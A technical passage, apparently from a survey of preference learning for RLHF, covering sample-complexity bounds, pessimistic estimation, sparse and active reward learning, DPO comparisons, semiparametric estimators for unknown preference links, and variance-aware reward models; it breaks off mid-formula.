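Large-sample theory, which weights each pair by its own curvature, gives a more realistic figure. If most pairs are close to 50/50, the error is roughly 2√(d/n), or 0.57. An error of that size would shift the prediction for a pair whose true probability is 0.731 to about 0.61 or 0.83. Halving the error requires four times as many labels, or 200,000.

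The calculation assumes that each of the 4,096 directions requires the same amount of data. If the feature differences span only 500 directions, d becomes 500 and √(d/n) falls to 0.1. The calculation also assumes that the true reward is linear in these features. If it isn't, more labels bring the estimate closer to the best linear approximation on the compared pairs but don't reduce the error of that approximation.

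The value of √(d/n) also can't be converted into an accuracy. It is 0.64 for the linear heads that Pukdee and colleagues fitted to 10,000 pairs each, yet every head ranked at least 74% of test pairs correctly.

### Why the bound does not limit the value gap

The norm ‖u‖_Σ averages the error over pairs that raters compared, but a policy chooses among responses that may differ in other ways. For a new pair with feature difference w, Cauchy-Schwarz gives

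error in the reward difference = |w·u| ≤ ‖w‖_{Σ⁻¹} ‖u‖_Σ

The factor ‖w‖_{Σ⁻¹} measures how poorly the data cover w. In the running example, suppose the compared responses typically differ by 0.2 in accuracy and by only 10 words in length, and the two differences are uncorrelated. The factor is then about 60 for the earlier choice between a 200-word response and a slightly less accurate 800-word one. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the compared pairs therefore allows an error of 6 on this pair, so the estimate could favour the longer response by 2.8 when it is worse by 3.2.

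In Zhu and colleagues' four-action construction, this causes a failure that more data does not fix. Only one of the n comparisons informs the first weight, so Σ is diagonal with entries 1/n and 1 − 1/n (leaving out the coordinate that is always zero). When the worse action wins that comparison (probability 0.269), raising the first weight always improves the fit, so only the cap of 2 on the length of the weight vector limits the estimate. If the second weight is estimated close to its true value of 0.1, the first is estimated at about 1.36, although its true value is −1. This error of 2.36 contributes only 2.36/√n to the Σ-weighted norm, or 0.024 for 10,000 comparisons, but it makes the greedy policy pick a bad action and lose at least 1 in reward.

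The written proof covers n above 500, where the second weight is unlikely to be far off, and gives an expected loss of at least 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13, which the paper rounds down to 0.1. The claim also holds for smaller n, because the greedy policy chooses badly whenever the first weight is positive, whatever the second weight is. After the misleading label, the first weight can be negative only if the first action wins nearly all its comparisons with the second, so that the cap forces a tradeoff between the two weights. This has at most about a 2% chance of happening, so the expected loss is at least 0.26 for every n above 1.

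### Pessimistic estimation

Pessimism chooses the policy with the best lower confidence bound instead of the best estimate. Let φ_π be the average feature vector of the responses that a policy π chooses, v a reference feature vector, and f the radius of the confidence region, meaning the bound on ‖u‖_Σ from above. Zhu and colleagues choose the policy that maximises

θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f ‖φ_π − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}

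The first term is the estimated reward relative to the reference. The second is the most by which that estimate could be too high, given that the true weights lie within f of θ̂. (When Σ is not invertible, Σ + λI takes its place.)

The guarantee follows in three steps. As long as the true weights are in the confidence region, no policy's true value is below its lower bound. The chosen policy's lower bound is at least as high as the target policy's, since it maximises the lower bound. And the target's lower bound is at most 2f‖φ_target − v‖_{Σ⁻¹} below its true value. So

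value gap ≤ 2f ‖φ_target − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}

This bound requires the data to cover only the target policy. The data can contain almost no information about bad responses, because those responses then get a large penalty and the pessimistic policy avoids them. A greedy policy, by contrast, needs accurate estimates of every response it might mistake for the best. The target can be any policy the data cover, even if they do not cover the optimal one.

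In the four-action example, let v be the third action's features, which are all zero. The coverage term is about 1 for the fourth action, which is the best, and about √n for the two bad actions. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, the penalty on the best action shrinks too, but the penalty on the bad actions stays constant. The theory sets that constant penalty well above 1.7, the highest estimated reward the bad actions can have under the cap. The pessimistic policy therefore picks the third action, losing 0.1, until there are enough comparisons to show that the fourth is better. It then picks the fourth and loses nothing. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, which ran each sample size 100 times, the pessimistic policy's value gap shrank with more data, but the greedy policy's did not.

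They also prove that no method can do much better in general. For large enough n, every method has a value gap of order Λ√(d/n) or more on some problem whose coverage term is at most Λ.

The reference vector v affects which policy is chosen when coverage is poor. The 800-word response has an estimated reward 2.8 higher than the 200-word response, with a possible error of 6. If v is the shorter response's features, the longer one's lower bound is −3.2 and the policy picks the shorter, which is correct. If v is the longer response's features, the shorter one's lower bound is −8.8 and the policy picks the longer. Pessimism therefore favours responses that resemble the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

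They also see their analysis as a reason to use the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF. The KL penalty differs from pessimism because it depends on how likely the reference model was to write a response, not on Σ. The two have similar effects to the extent that the labelled pairs came from the reference model. If the two responses in every pair shown to raters were similar in length, the KL penalty would still allow any length that the reference model often produces.

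### Rankings of several responses

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several responses, such as those from InstructGPT's labellers, by treating each ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of K responses with probability proportional to exp(r), then the best of those left, and so on. If three responses have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the rater ranks them from highest to lowest reward with probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

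The weights can be fitted either by maximising the likelihood of whole rankings or, as the InstructGPT team did, by splitting each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treating them as separate comparisons. Splitting still converges to the true weights, because under Plackett-Luce the probability that one response ranks above another is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. But the pairs are not independent. A ranking of nine responses has 362,880 possible outcomes, so it contains at most 18.5 bits of information, although it produces 36 binary labels.

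Zhu and colleagues bound the error of both methods, where n is the number of rankings and Σ is averaged over all the pairs within them. The split method's bound has the same form as the bound for single comparisons, but the whole-ranking method's bound has an extra factor of K². They attribute the extra factor to a loose analysis, since standard theory shows that the whole-ranking estimator has the smaller variance as n grows. In their simulations, which used random three-dimensional features and between 10 and 500 rankings, both methods converged. The whole-ranking method had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4. Neither bound improves as K grows, so the bounds do not show how many single comparisons a ranking of nine items is equivalent to.

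### When only a few features matter

The bound would be much better if most of the 4,096 weights were zero. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) assumes that only k of the d weights are non-zero, and that which ones is unknown. Its results are for the squared error ‖u‖²_Σ, so we have to take square roots to compare them with the bounds above.

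If only k of the d features have non-zero weights, the best possible rate for the squared error falls from d/n to k log(d/k)/n. The logarithmic factor arises because the relevant features aren't known in advance. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate when restricted to weight vectors with at most k non-zero entries, but that means fitting a separate model for each subset of k features. For k = 40 and d = 4,096, there are more than 10⁹⁶ subsets.

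The practical alternative adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, with a coefficient of order 1/√n. This ℓ₁ penalty keeps the problem convex and sets many weights to exactly zero, because a weight moves away from zero only if it reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Yao and colleagues prove two rates for this estimator, and the faster one needs a condition on the eigenvalues of Σ. With k = 40, d = 4,096 and n = 50,000, and leaving out all constants, the rates are:

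| Estimator | Rate for squared error | Squared error | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum likelihood | d/n | 0.082 | 0.29 |
| Search over subsets | k log(d/k)/n | 0.0037 | 0.06 |
| ℓ₁ penalty, with the condition on Σ | k log d/n | 0.0067 | 0.08 |
| ℓ₁ penalty, without it | √(k log d/n) | 0.082 | 0.29 |

Without the condition on Σ, the guarantee for the ℓ₁ penalty is no better here than the one that ignores sparsity. It would be better only if n were below d²/(k log d), which is about 50,000, so the slower rate is useful mainly when labels are scarce.

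The constants are again large. For the subset search with a largest reward difference of 1, Yao and colleagues' formula multiplies the rate by about 1,300. At 50,000 labels, the bound on the squared error is then about 5, whereas always predicting zero gives a squared error of at most 1. These results indicate how the number of labels should grow with d and k, but not how many a particular project needs.

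Yao and colleagues found that estimators designed for sparse weights predicted preferences more accurately than the usual baselines on both synthetic data and language-model preference data. How far this generalises depends on the features. When each feature records whether a word appears in a text, a few words may plausibly determine a reader's preference. The coordinates of a neural network's hidden layer are harder to interpret, and sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the features by 45 degrees turns the weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which represent the same reward but are no longer sparse. Such a rotation changes the predictions of maximum likelihood only when an ℓ₁ penalty is added.

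### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer who can choose which pairs to compare can improve Σ, and with it the coverage term. The average of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ over the compared pairs is always d, so its largest value over all candidate pairs is at least d. In 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that the allocation of labels that maximises the determinant of Σ brings this largest value down to exactly d. Under this optimal design, the error on any candidate pair is at most √d times ‖u‖_Σ, whereas a poor choice of pairs has no such limit.

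The optimal design depends only on the features, so a developer can compute it before collecting any labels. An active method instead chooses each pair after seeing the earlier labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest always comparing the pair with the largest ‖δ‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}, the pair that past comparisons cover least.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, develop this idea and show what can go wrong without it. Their example has N prompts, each with two possible responses. The feature difference between the better and the worse response is (1, 0) for all but one prompt, and (−1/2, √3/2) for the remaining one. The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the better response has a reward α/2 higher on every prompt. A random sample of T prompts, with T much smaller than N, will probably miss the unusual prompt. If it does, and the better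 response wins every comparison, maximum likelihood with the norm of the weights capped at α returns (α, 0). These weights rank the responses correctly on the ordinary prompts but favour the worse response on the unusual one.

Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1), which makes rater errors so rare that this outcome has probability at least 1 − 2T/N. For N = 10,000 prompts and T = 500 labels, the probability is at least 0.9 and the loss on the unusual prompt is 9.2. The average loss is only 0.0009. Das and colleagues measure the value gap on the worst prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues average over prompts, so the result is an argument against random sampling mainly for developers who care about rare prompts rather than average quality.

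The Active Preference Optimization (APO) algorithm repeatedly fits the weights to the labels so far, computes the uncertainty ‖δ‖_{H⁻¹} for every available pair on every prompt, and requests a label for the most uncertain pair. The matrix H is a sum of δδᵀ over past comparisons, each weighted by its curvature p(1 − p), plus a small multiple of the identity. After T labels, the algorithm averages all its past estimates and acts greedily on the average.

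Ignoring logarithms and the cap on the weights, the gap on the worst prompt is then of order d√(κ/T), where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), the same quantity as 1/γ above. The bound has no coverage term because the algorithm always labels a pair at least as uncertain as the pair on which the final policy might err, and each label reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, which limits the total uncertainty over T rounds. The bound also grows more slowly with the reward range, as √κ rather than the 1/γ in Zhu and colleagues' bound. Das and colleagues believe that √κ is unavoidable when the error is measured in rewards rather than choice probabilities.

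A guarantee that covers every prompt and response scales as d/√n, which is larger than √(d/n) by a factor of √d. In the worked example, d/√n is 18.3, so this guarantee needs n well above d², which is about 17 million labels. The selection rule can also choose pairs whose winner is already obvious, because it favors large uncertainty without discounting such pairs, and labels on them provide little information.

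Das and colleagues tested a version of APO that requests labels in batches. In the first experiment, a sentiment classifier labelled pairs of film-review texts, and the reward model used features from GPT-2. The pool held 5,000 pairs, and APO reached higher accuracy with 5% of the labels than random selection did with 40%. A policy trained on APO's reward model with 10% of the labels beat one trained on the best reward model from random selection in about 60% of comparisons.

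The second experiment used dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and Google's Gemma-2b model, with another reward model as the judge. APO again won about 60% of the time. To show the value of careful selection, Das and colleagues built the training set so that 4,500 of its 8,000 pairs had small reward differences. The advantage could be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

### Comparison with direct preference optimization

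Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref, it treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of response y and minimises the usual logistic loss. The policy π is the optimal KL-penalised policy under this reward. DPO and two-stage RLHF therefore fit the same kind of data with the same loss but estimate different functions.

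With unlimited data, whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on what the reward model and the policy can represent. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two methods do equally well if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimal policy. If only the reward model can represent its target, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the policy can, DPO has the advantage.

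With limited data, they find a gap even when both models are adequate. Their example is a two-token response whose reward is the sum of two terms. One term depends on the first token and has only k non-zero weights out of d, and the other depends on both tokens through a single feature. A reward model needs only those k weights for the first token. A policy generates the first token before the second, so its weights must also account for how good the continuations are likely to be.

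Suppose two opening tokens have the same direct reward. After the first, the reference model's continuation is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, and after the second it is always worth 1 (in units of β). Both continuations average 1, but the optimal KL-penalised policy favours the first opening because the policy can then favour the better continuation. The log of the average of exp(reward) is 1.43 for the first and 1 for the second. DPO has to learn this difference of 0.43, although it is not part of the opening token's reward. When the reference model's behaviour varies with many features, this extra term can make all d of the policy's weights non-zero, even though the reward's weights are sparse.

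Shi and colleagues then apply the sparse rates. The error of the reward model is of order √(k log d/n) with an ℓ₁ penalty, or k log d/n with the subset search, while the error of DPO is at least of order d/n. Their proof makes several assumptions:

- Both methods know the true weights for the second token, so only the first token's weights are open.
- The reward is sparse in the given features, and the reward model uses an estimator that exploits this.
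- The result shows that some problem with this gap exists, not that typical problems have it.
- The error concerns estimated rewards on the compared pairs, so it does not include coverage or any failure in the later reinforcement learning.

The guarantee for the ℓ₁ penalty is below DPO's lower bound only when n is less than about d²/(k log d). With d = 4,096 and k = 40, and again without constants, the guarantee is 0.26 and the lower bound is 0.82 at 5,000 labels, but both are 0.08 at 50,000. With more labels than that, only the subset search has a proven advantage over DPO, and nobody can run it at this scale. The ℓ₁ estimator may still do better than DPO in practice, particularly if Σ satisfies the condition for the faster rate.

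Shi and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis by Nika and colleagues, without sparsity, that ranks the two methods differently. It measures reward without the KL penalty and gives a statistical error of order √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO. With β = 0.1 and d = 4,096, DPO's rate is smaller than RLHF's above about 410,000 labels. Which method needs fewer labels therefore depends on the structure of the reward and the amount of data.

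Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, either with a reward head or with DPO, and compared the learned rewards. The explicit reward model did better than DPO as the number of pairs fell, both on labels for the better response and on labels for the safer one. This result is in the direction the theory predicts, but it does not show that sparsity was the cause.

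## When the preference link is unknown

The error bounds for linear rewards depend on a logistic preference link, but nobody has shown that raters' choices follow one. Suppose we know only that Ψ is increasing and that Ψ(t) + Ψ(−t) = 1. The comparisons then no longer determine the scale of the reward. If we double every reward and replace Ψ(t) with Ψ(t/2), every choice probability stays the same. A win rate of 73.1% could come from a reward difference of 1 and the logistic curve, or from a difference of 2 and a curve half as steep. (An unknown reward link σ*, which acts on each response before any comparison, is a different problem.)

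The reward's scale affects a KL-penalised policy but not a greedy one. For a linear reward, the comparisons can still determine the direction of θ (the ratios between the weights). But assuming the wrong link can distort these ratios as well as the scale.

### How a wrong link biases the weights

Take the running example, with true weights of 2 on accuracy and −0.5 on length in hundreds of words. Suppose raters follow the logistic model on 80% of pairs and click at random on the rest. The true link is then 0.1 + 0.8 × logistic(t), which is increasing and symmetric but never rises above 0.9. Half of the compared pairs differ only in accuracy, by 0.5, and the other half differ only in length, by 800 words. With unlimited labels, logistic regression gives:

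| Pairs differ in | True reward difference | Win rate of the better response | Fitted reward difference | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by 0.5 | 1 | 68.5% | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Length, by 800 words | 4 | 88.6% | 2.05 | −0.26 |

The random clicks shrink the larger difference by about half but the smaller one by only 22%. The accuracy weight is therefore 6.1 times the size of the length weight, when it should be 4 times. If one new response is 200 words longer and 0.4 more accurate than another, its true reward is 0.2 lower but its fitted reward is 0.11 higher, so a greedy policy picks the worse response.

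More labels on the same kinds of pairs would not correct this problem. The fitted model already matches both win rates exactly, so held-out pairs of these kinds would not reveal it. Pairs that differ in both features would reveal it. In the new pair, the longer response wins 46% of comparisons, but the fitted model predicts 53%.

### Gaussian features

Whether a wrong link biases the ratios depends on how the feature differences are distributed. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, study features that follow a Gaussian distribution. They show that a simple average then recovers the direction of θ for any smooth, symmetric link that rises from 0 to 1. Let Y be +1 if y₁ wins and −1 if it loses. Up to a constant factor, their estimator is

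θ̂ = Σ⁻¹ × (average of Yδ)

where δ is the feature difference and Σ the difference covariance.

Whitening the differences shows why this works. If w = Σ^(−1/2)δ, the coordinates of w are independent standard normal variables. The reward difference θ·δ equals a·w, where a = Σ^(1/2)θ, so the label depends only on the component of w along a. The components perpendicular to a are independent of that component, and therefore of the label, so they still average to zero after multiplication by Y. The average of Yw is therefore a multiple of a, and the multiple is positive because y₁ wins more often when a·w is positive. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) again gives a positive multiple of θ.

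Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables, also gives the length of the average. For any smooth function h, the expected value of h(δ)δ is Σ times the expected gradient of h. Here h is the expected label, 2Ψ(θ·δ) − 1, and its gradient is 2Ψ′(θ·δ)θ. So

Σ⁻¹E[Yδ] = cθ, with c = 2E[Ψ′(θ·δ)]

The constant c depends on the unknown link, so the scale remains undetermined, but c is the same for every weight. Raters who click at random on 20% of pairs reduce the slope Ψ′ by a fifth everywhere. With Gaussian features, this would shrink both weights in the example by a fifth and leave their ratio at 4.

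If Σ is known and every comparison uses two new responses, the estimator averages n independent whitened vectors whose mean squared length is d, so the root-mean-square value of ‖θ̂ − cθ‖_Σ is at most √(d/n). Maximum likelihood with a known link has the same rate. Dividing the error by c puts it on the scale of the true weights. Here c is the average slope of the link over all pairs, whereas the earlier bound used the lowest slope.

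The analysis is harder when several pairs share a response, because their terms are no longer independent. For this case, Kadıoğlu and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires about d/ε² responses for an error of ε and, with N responses, about dN/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance.

The whitened average relies on the Gaussian assumption. On the two kinds of pairs in the table, it makes the accuracy weight 7.7 times the length weight, which is further from the truth than the logistic regression result. If the differences were Gaussian, logistic regression would also find the right direction. Any fitted weight at right angles to *a* would add noise unrelated to the label to the predicted reward difference, and because the loss is convex, this noise would raise the expected loss.

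Arya and Ong (2026), in *Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits*, give a more general form of Stein's identity. It replaces Σ⁻¹δ with −∇log p(δ), where p is the density of δ, so it also applies when δ is not Gaussian. But p is very hard to estimate for the thousands of coordinates in a hidden layer. They use the Gaussian case for a learner that chooses between two actions and sees a numerical reward.

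### Estimators from econometrics

Economists who study consumer choice faced the same problem decades ago and developed estimators that do not need Gaussian features. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) reviews these estimators and adapts some of them to language models.

Charles Manski's maximum score estimator (1975) chooses the weights θ for which the sign of the estimated reward difference, θ·δ, matches the label in as many pairs as possible. It requires only that the better response wins more than half the time, so the link can vary between pairs. But its error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many labels.

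Aaron Han's maximum rank correlation estimator (1987) uses the sizes of the reward differences θ·δ by comparing pairs with other pairs. It compares each pair in which y₁ won with each pair in which y₁ lost, and chooses the weights θ that most often give the larger θ·δ to the pair y₁ won. This works for any increasing link, since a larger reward difference always means a higher chance of winning, but all pairs must share the same link. The error shrinks as n^(−1/2).

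Roger Klein and Richard Spady (1993) estimate the link together with the weights. For each candidate θ, they regress the labels on θ·δ to get a smooth curve, then use the curve to compute the likelihood of the labels. Their estimator attains the lowest asymptotic variance possible with an unknown link, which Han's generally does not. Stephen Cosslett derived this limit, and his own estimator (1983) fits the best non-decreasing curve for each θ.

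### Treating a policy as an index

These estimators were designed for a linear reward with a modest number of weights. Kallus replaces the linear reward with a function computed from a policy, which can be a language model.

The target is the policy π* that maximises the average reward subject to a budget on its divergence from the reference policy. Kallus allows a family of divergences, of which KL is the simplest case. With KL, π* is the exponentially reweighted policy of ordinary RLHF, with β set to the value β* that uses the whole budget. Taking logarithms gives

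r(x, y) = β* log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ(x)

where λ(x) depends only on the prompt. For any policy π, define the index

q_π = log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))

The term λ(x) cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses, so the probability that raters prefer y₁ is Ψ(β*q), where q is the index of π*. Because Ψ is unknown, we can absorb β* into it by defining a new link Ψ̃(t) = Ψ(β*t). This gives a single-index model, in which the outcome depends on the prompt and both responses only through one number. To fit it, we assume that the learner's policy class contains π*, which is called policy realizability. DPO uses the same index but fixes the link as logistic.

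The index can come from any class of functions, including neural networks, because the aim is to learn a policy rather than to estimate a particular parameter, such as the coefficient an economist would need to measure how much consumers value fuel economy. Once the divergence budget is fixed, multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a function of the prompt does not change the optimal policy, so the learner only has to find log(π*/π_ref) up to these two changes. Kallus measures the remaining error as a root-mean-square distance after the best such rescaling and shift, and proves that the error in the policy is at most a constant times this distance. The proof requires the compared pairs to cover the responses the reference policy generates, which they do if both responses in each pair are independent samples from it.

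After training, the developer still has to choose the temperature that meets the budget. This requires only unlabeled prompts. With m prompts, it adds an error of order 1/√m, up to a logarithmic factor.

If the class does not contain π*, the preferences still follow a single-index model, but no policy in the class has the right index. Each of Kallus's methods would then target its own best approximation, and these approximations can differ. His theorems do not cover this case.

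### Why reward differences must add up

If the link is unknown, the choice probabilities could in principle leave more than the scale of the reward undetermined. Suppose the true index is q* and another index q satisfies q* = m(q) for some increasing function m. Both indices fit the choice probabilities perfectly, each with its own link. If m could be any increasing function, the comparisons would show which reward differences are larger but not by how much.

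Chains of three responses rule out most of these curves. For responses A, B and C to the same prompt, the difference between A and C is the sum of the difference between A and B and the difference between B and C. This holds for q and also for q*, so with u = q(A, B) and v = q(B, C),

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

This is Cauchy's functional equation. On an interval around zero, its only increasing solutions are straight lines through the origin, so only the scale of m remains free. For example, m cannot square positive differences. Two steps of 1 make a step of 2, but squaring gives 1 for each small step and 4 for the large one, and 1 + 1 is not 4.

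The argument requires the responses to vary enough. Kallus assumes that for every reward difference u in the possible range and every small v, some prompt has three responses with those differences, and that raters could compare all three pairs. If each prompt has only two possible responses, no chain exists, and the squaring function fits as well as the truth.

Three responses per prompt are not enough if the rewards take only a few values. Suppose every prompt has responses worth 0, 1 and 3, so the differences are 1, 2 and 3. Changing the rewards to 0, 1.2 and 3 gives differences of 1.2, 1.8 and 3. These are in the same order, so some link makes the new rewards fit every choice probability. But no choice of β makes the two sets of rewards lead to the same KL-penalised policy. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 avoid this problem because the two smaller differences have equal win rates, which shows that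 they are equal.

Most preference datasets label only one pair of responses per prompt. The argument still holds, because it concerns all the responses that the sampling process could produce. But such a dataset never contains a complete chain, so a learner can combine information from different prompts only by assuming that the reward follows a common pattern across them.

### Profiling, orthogonalizing and ranking

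Kallus turns three of the econometric ideas into training methods under the general name Semiparametric Preference Optimization (SPO).

Profiled SPO (PSPO) follows Cosslett. For each candidate policy, it sorts the comparisons by their index and fits the non-decreasing curve that makes the labels most likely. The pool adjacent violators algorithm does this by averaging neighbouring values wherever the curve would otherwise fall. Labels of 0, 1, 0, 1 in order of the index become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. PSPO then picks the policy whose fitted curve gives the labels the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that the learned policy converges to π* but gives no rate. The fitted curve is a step function, which makes the loss rough and hard to optimise. The practical version therefore alternates between fitting the curve and taking gradient steps with the curve held fixed.

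Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) follows Klein and Spady in estimating the probability of a win at each value of the index by a smooth regression, for example a weighted average of the labels of comparisons with a similar index. An error in this curve affects the learned policy only at second order, so an error of 0.1 contributes an error on the order of 0.01. If the link is smooth enough, estimating it does not slow convergence. The regression curve may slope either way, so the method cannot distinguish the right index from its negative, which would favour the worst responses. Checking whether the index and the labels are positively correlated determines the sign.

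Ranking SPO (RSPO) follows Han and needs no estimate of the link. Let s_i be the index of the chosen response relative to the rejected one in comparison i. When the link is symmetric, RSPO maximises the share of pairs of comparisons with s_i + s_j > 0. An s_i of −0.5 paired with an s_j of 2 counts towards this share, but paired with an s_j of 0.2 it does not, so the size of the differences matters as well as their sign. Since the share has no useful gradient, Kallus replaces it with the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−(s_i + s_j))). DPO's loss has the same form but uses one comparison at a time.

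The proven rates depend on how rich the class of indices is. In the table below, a simple class has a finite complexity measure similar to a number of parameters. For the richer class, the number of functions needed to approximate every index to within ε grows like exp(1/ε²).

| Method | Treatment of the link | Error, simple class | Error, richer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPO | Best non-decreasing curve | No rate | No rate |
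| OSPO | Smooth regression | √(log n/n) | n^(−1/4) |
| RSPO | None needed | √(log n/n) | n^(−1/12) |

For the richer class, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with OSPO and 4,096 times as much with RSPO, although the RSPO figure is an upper bound that also assumes the indices have bounded densities. Both rates assume a stronger version of the identification condition, which requires that if some curve applied to a candidate index comes close to the true index, a straight line applied to that candidate comes nearly as close. The theorems also assume exact optimisation, and the RSPO theorem covers the count but not the logistic loss that replaces it.

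### Experiments with a known reward and a changing link

Kallus tested the methods on simulated labels, so that only the link varied. In the first experiment, a small neural network defined the reward for 10 actions in contexts described by 20 Gaussian numbers. Each method trained on 1,000 comparisons, and he repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The link was an equal mixture of two logistic curves, 0.5 × logistic(4(u − s)) + 0.5 × logistic(4(u + s)), where u is the reward difference and s ranges from 0 to 1.5. It is as if half the raters favoured the first response by s and the other half favoured the second by s. At s = 0 the link is logistic, and a response better by 0.5 wins 88% of the time. At s = 1.5 the same response wins only 51% of the time, though a response better by 2 still wins 94%.

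He compared the average reward of the policies at a KL budget of 0.2. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO got worse as s grew. RSPO with its logistic loss withstood small shifts but got worse with larger ones. PSPO did somewhat worse than the best methods, but its reward stayed almost the same as the link changed. OSPO did best at every s.

The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, with prompts from UltraFeedback. A larger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, served as the true reward. For each of 5,000 prompts, the reference model generated two responses, and a link from the same family turned the difference in their scores into a label. At a KL budget of 0.5, the methods again performed similarly under the logistic link, and DPO again fell behind the others as the link became less like the logistic. This time RSPO was the most stable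 of the new methods, while PSPO and OSPO gave noisy results.

The language-model experiment was very small. Each run took 100 steps of 4 comparisons, so the gradient updates used at most 400 comparisons. The evaluation used 64 prompts and four repetitions, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. Both experiments show that a badly wrong link can hurt DPO, but neither measures how far human raters' choices depart from the logistic link, which determines how much these methods would help on real data.

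### Noise that varies between responses

All the estimators so far except maximum score assume the same link for every pair. That assumption fails if raters disagree more about some responses than others. For example, a joke might delight half of them and annoy the rest, while a correct answer to an arithmetic problem gets much the same reaction from everyone.

A Gaussian reward model represents this by extending the Thurstone model. Each response has a mean reward r, and the normal noise in raters' reactions to it has its own standard deviation s, so

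P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons cannot fully determine r and s. Besides the free constant for each prompt, they leave a free scale, since multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number changes nothing. The scale can even differ from prompt to prompt.

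Further ambiguity remains when a prompt has few responses. Once we fix the shift and scale, K responses have 2K − 2 unknown values but only K(K − 1)/2 choice probabilities. Three responses give four unknowns and three probabilities, so at least four responses are necessary unless features shared across prompts provide more information.

Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with anchor labels, which record whether a single response exceeds each of two fixed quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If a response exceeds threshold k with probability p_k, let z_k = Φ⁻¹(p_k), which equals (r − τ_k)/s. The two thresholds give two equations, and their solution is

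s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84.1% of raters place a response above 0 and 15.9% place it above 2, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so the mean r and the standard deviation s are both 1. If the shares are instead 69.1% and 30.9%, r is still 1 but s is 2. With only the first threshold, we could infer from the 84.1% that r equals s, but not the value of either.

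They also prove that, on fixed features, the estimates of both functions converge at the rate n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the smaller of the number of comparisons and the number of anchor labels, d is the number of features, and α measures how smooth the functions are. With α = 2 and 10 features, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. With thousands of features, the rate is too slow to be useful in practice.

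Fang and colleagues trained Llama models with one output for the mean and one for the variance. The anchor labels came from scores by the Skywork reward model or by DeepSeek models used as judges. After training a 3-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, a dataset with several raters per pair, they measured accuracy on RewardBench. A Bradley-Terry model reached 71.7%, a Gaussian model without anchors 73.2%, and the anchored model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge 80.4%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley-Terry model scored slightly higher than the same anchored model, 59.3% to 58.2%.

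Better identification may not be the main reason for the RewardBench gain. Shifting or rescaling r leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so removing that freedom cannot raise accuracy by itself. The anchor labels also add information from strong outside models, which the baselines did not have. The theory assumes that the same noisy reactions produce the comparisons and the anchor labels, but here the comparisons came from raters and the anchor labels from a model's scores. The fitted variance may therefore partly reflect how much the outside model's scores vary among similar responses, rather than how much raters disagree about each one.

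### Using only the sign of a preference

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid the link by using only which of two policies raters prefer. Their algorithm, Sign-SZPO, needs no reward model. At each step it does the following:

1. It moves the policy's parameters a short distance in a random Gaussian direction v.
2. It generates N pairs of batches, with D trajectories from the old policy in one batch and D from the new policy in the other.
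3. It asks raters which batch in each pair is better on average, and takes a majority vote.
4. It updates the parameters along v if the new policy wins the vote and along −v if it loses.

A short enough move along v improves the policy when v has a positive inner product with the gradient of the expected reward. The signed direction points along the gradient on average, by the same symmetry that makes rank regression work. The link must be smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing, with a positive slope at zero, but its shape doesn't otherwise matter.

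The batches are necessary because a policy with a higher average reward can lose most individual comparisons. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The second averages 4, but raters who almost never err prefer the first about 60% of the time. If they instead compare averages over ten trajectories from each policy and split ties evenly, they prefer the second about 97% of the time. But Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may struggle to judge the average quality of ten responses at once.

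They prove that the expected size of the gradient at a randomly chosen iteration is of order

√d × (√(H/T) + 1/(√Ψ′(0) N^(1/4)) + √ε_D)

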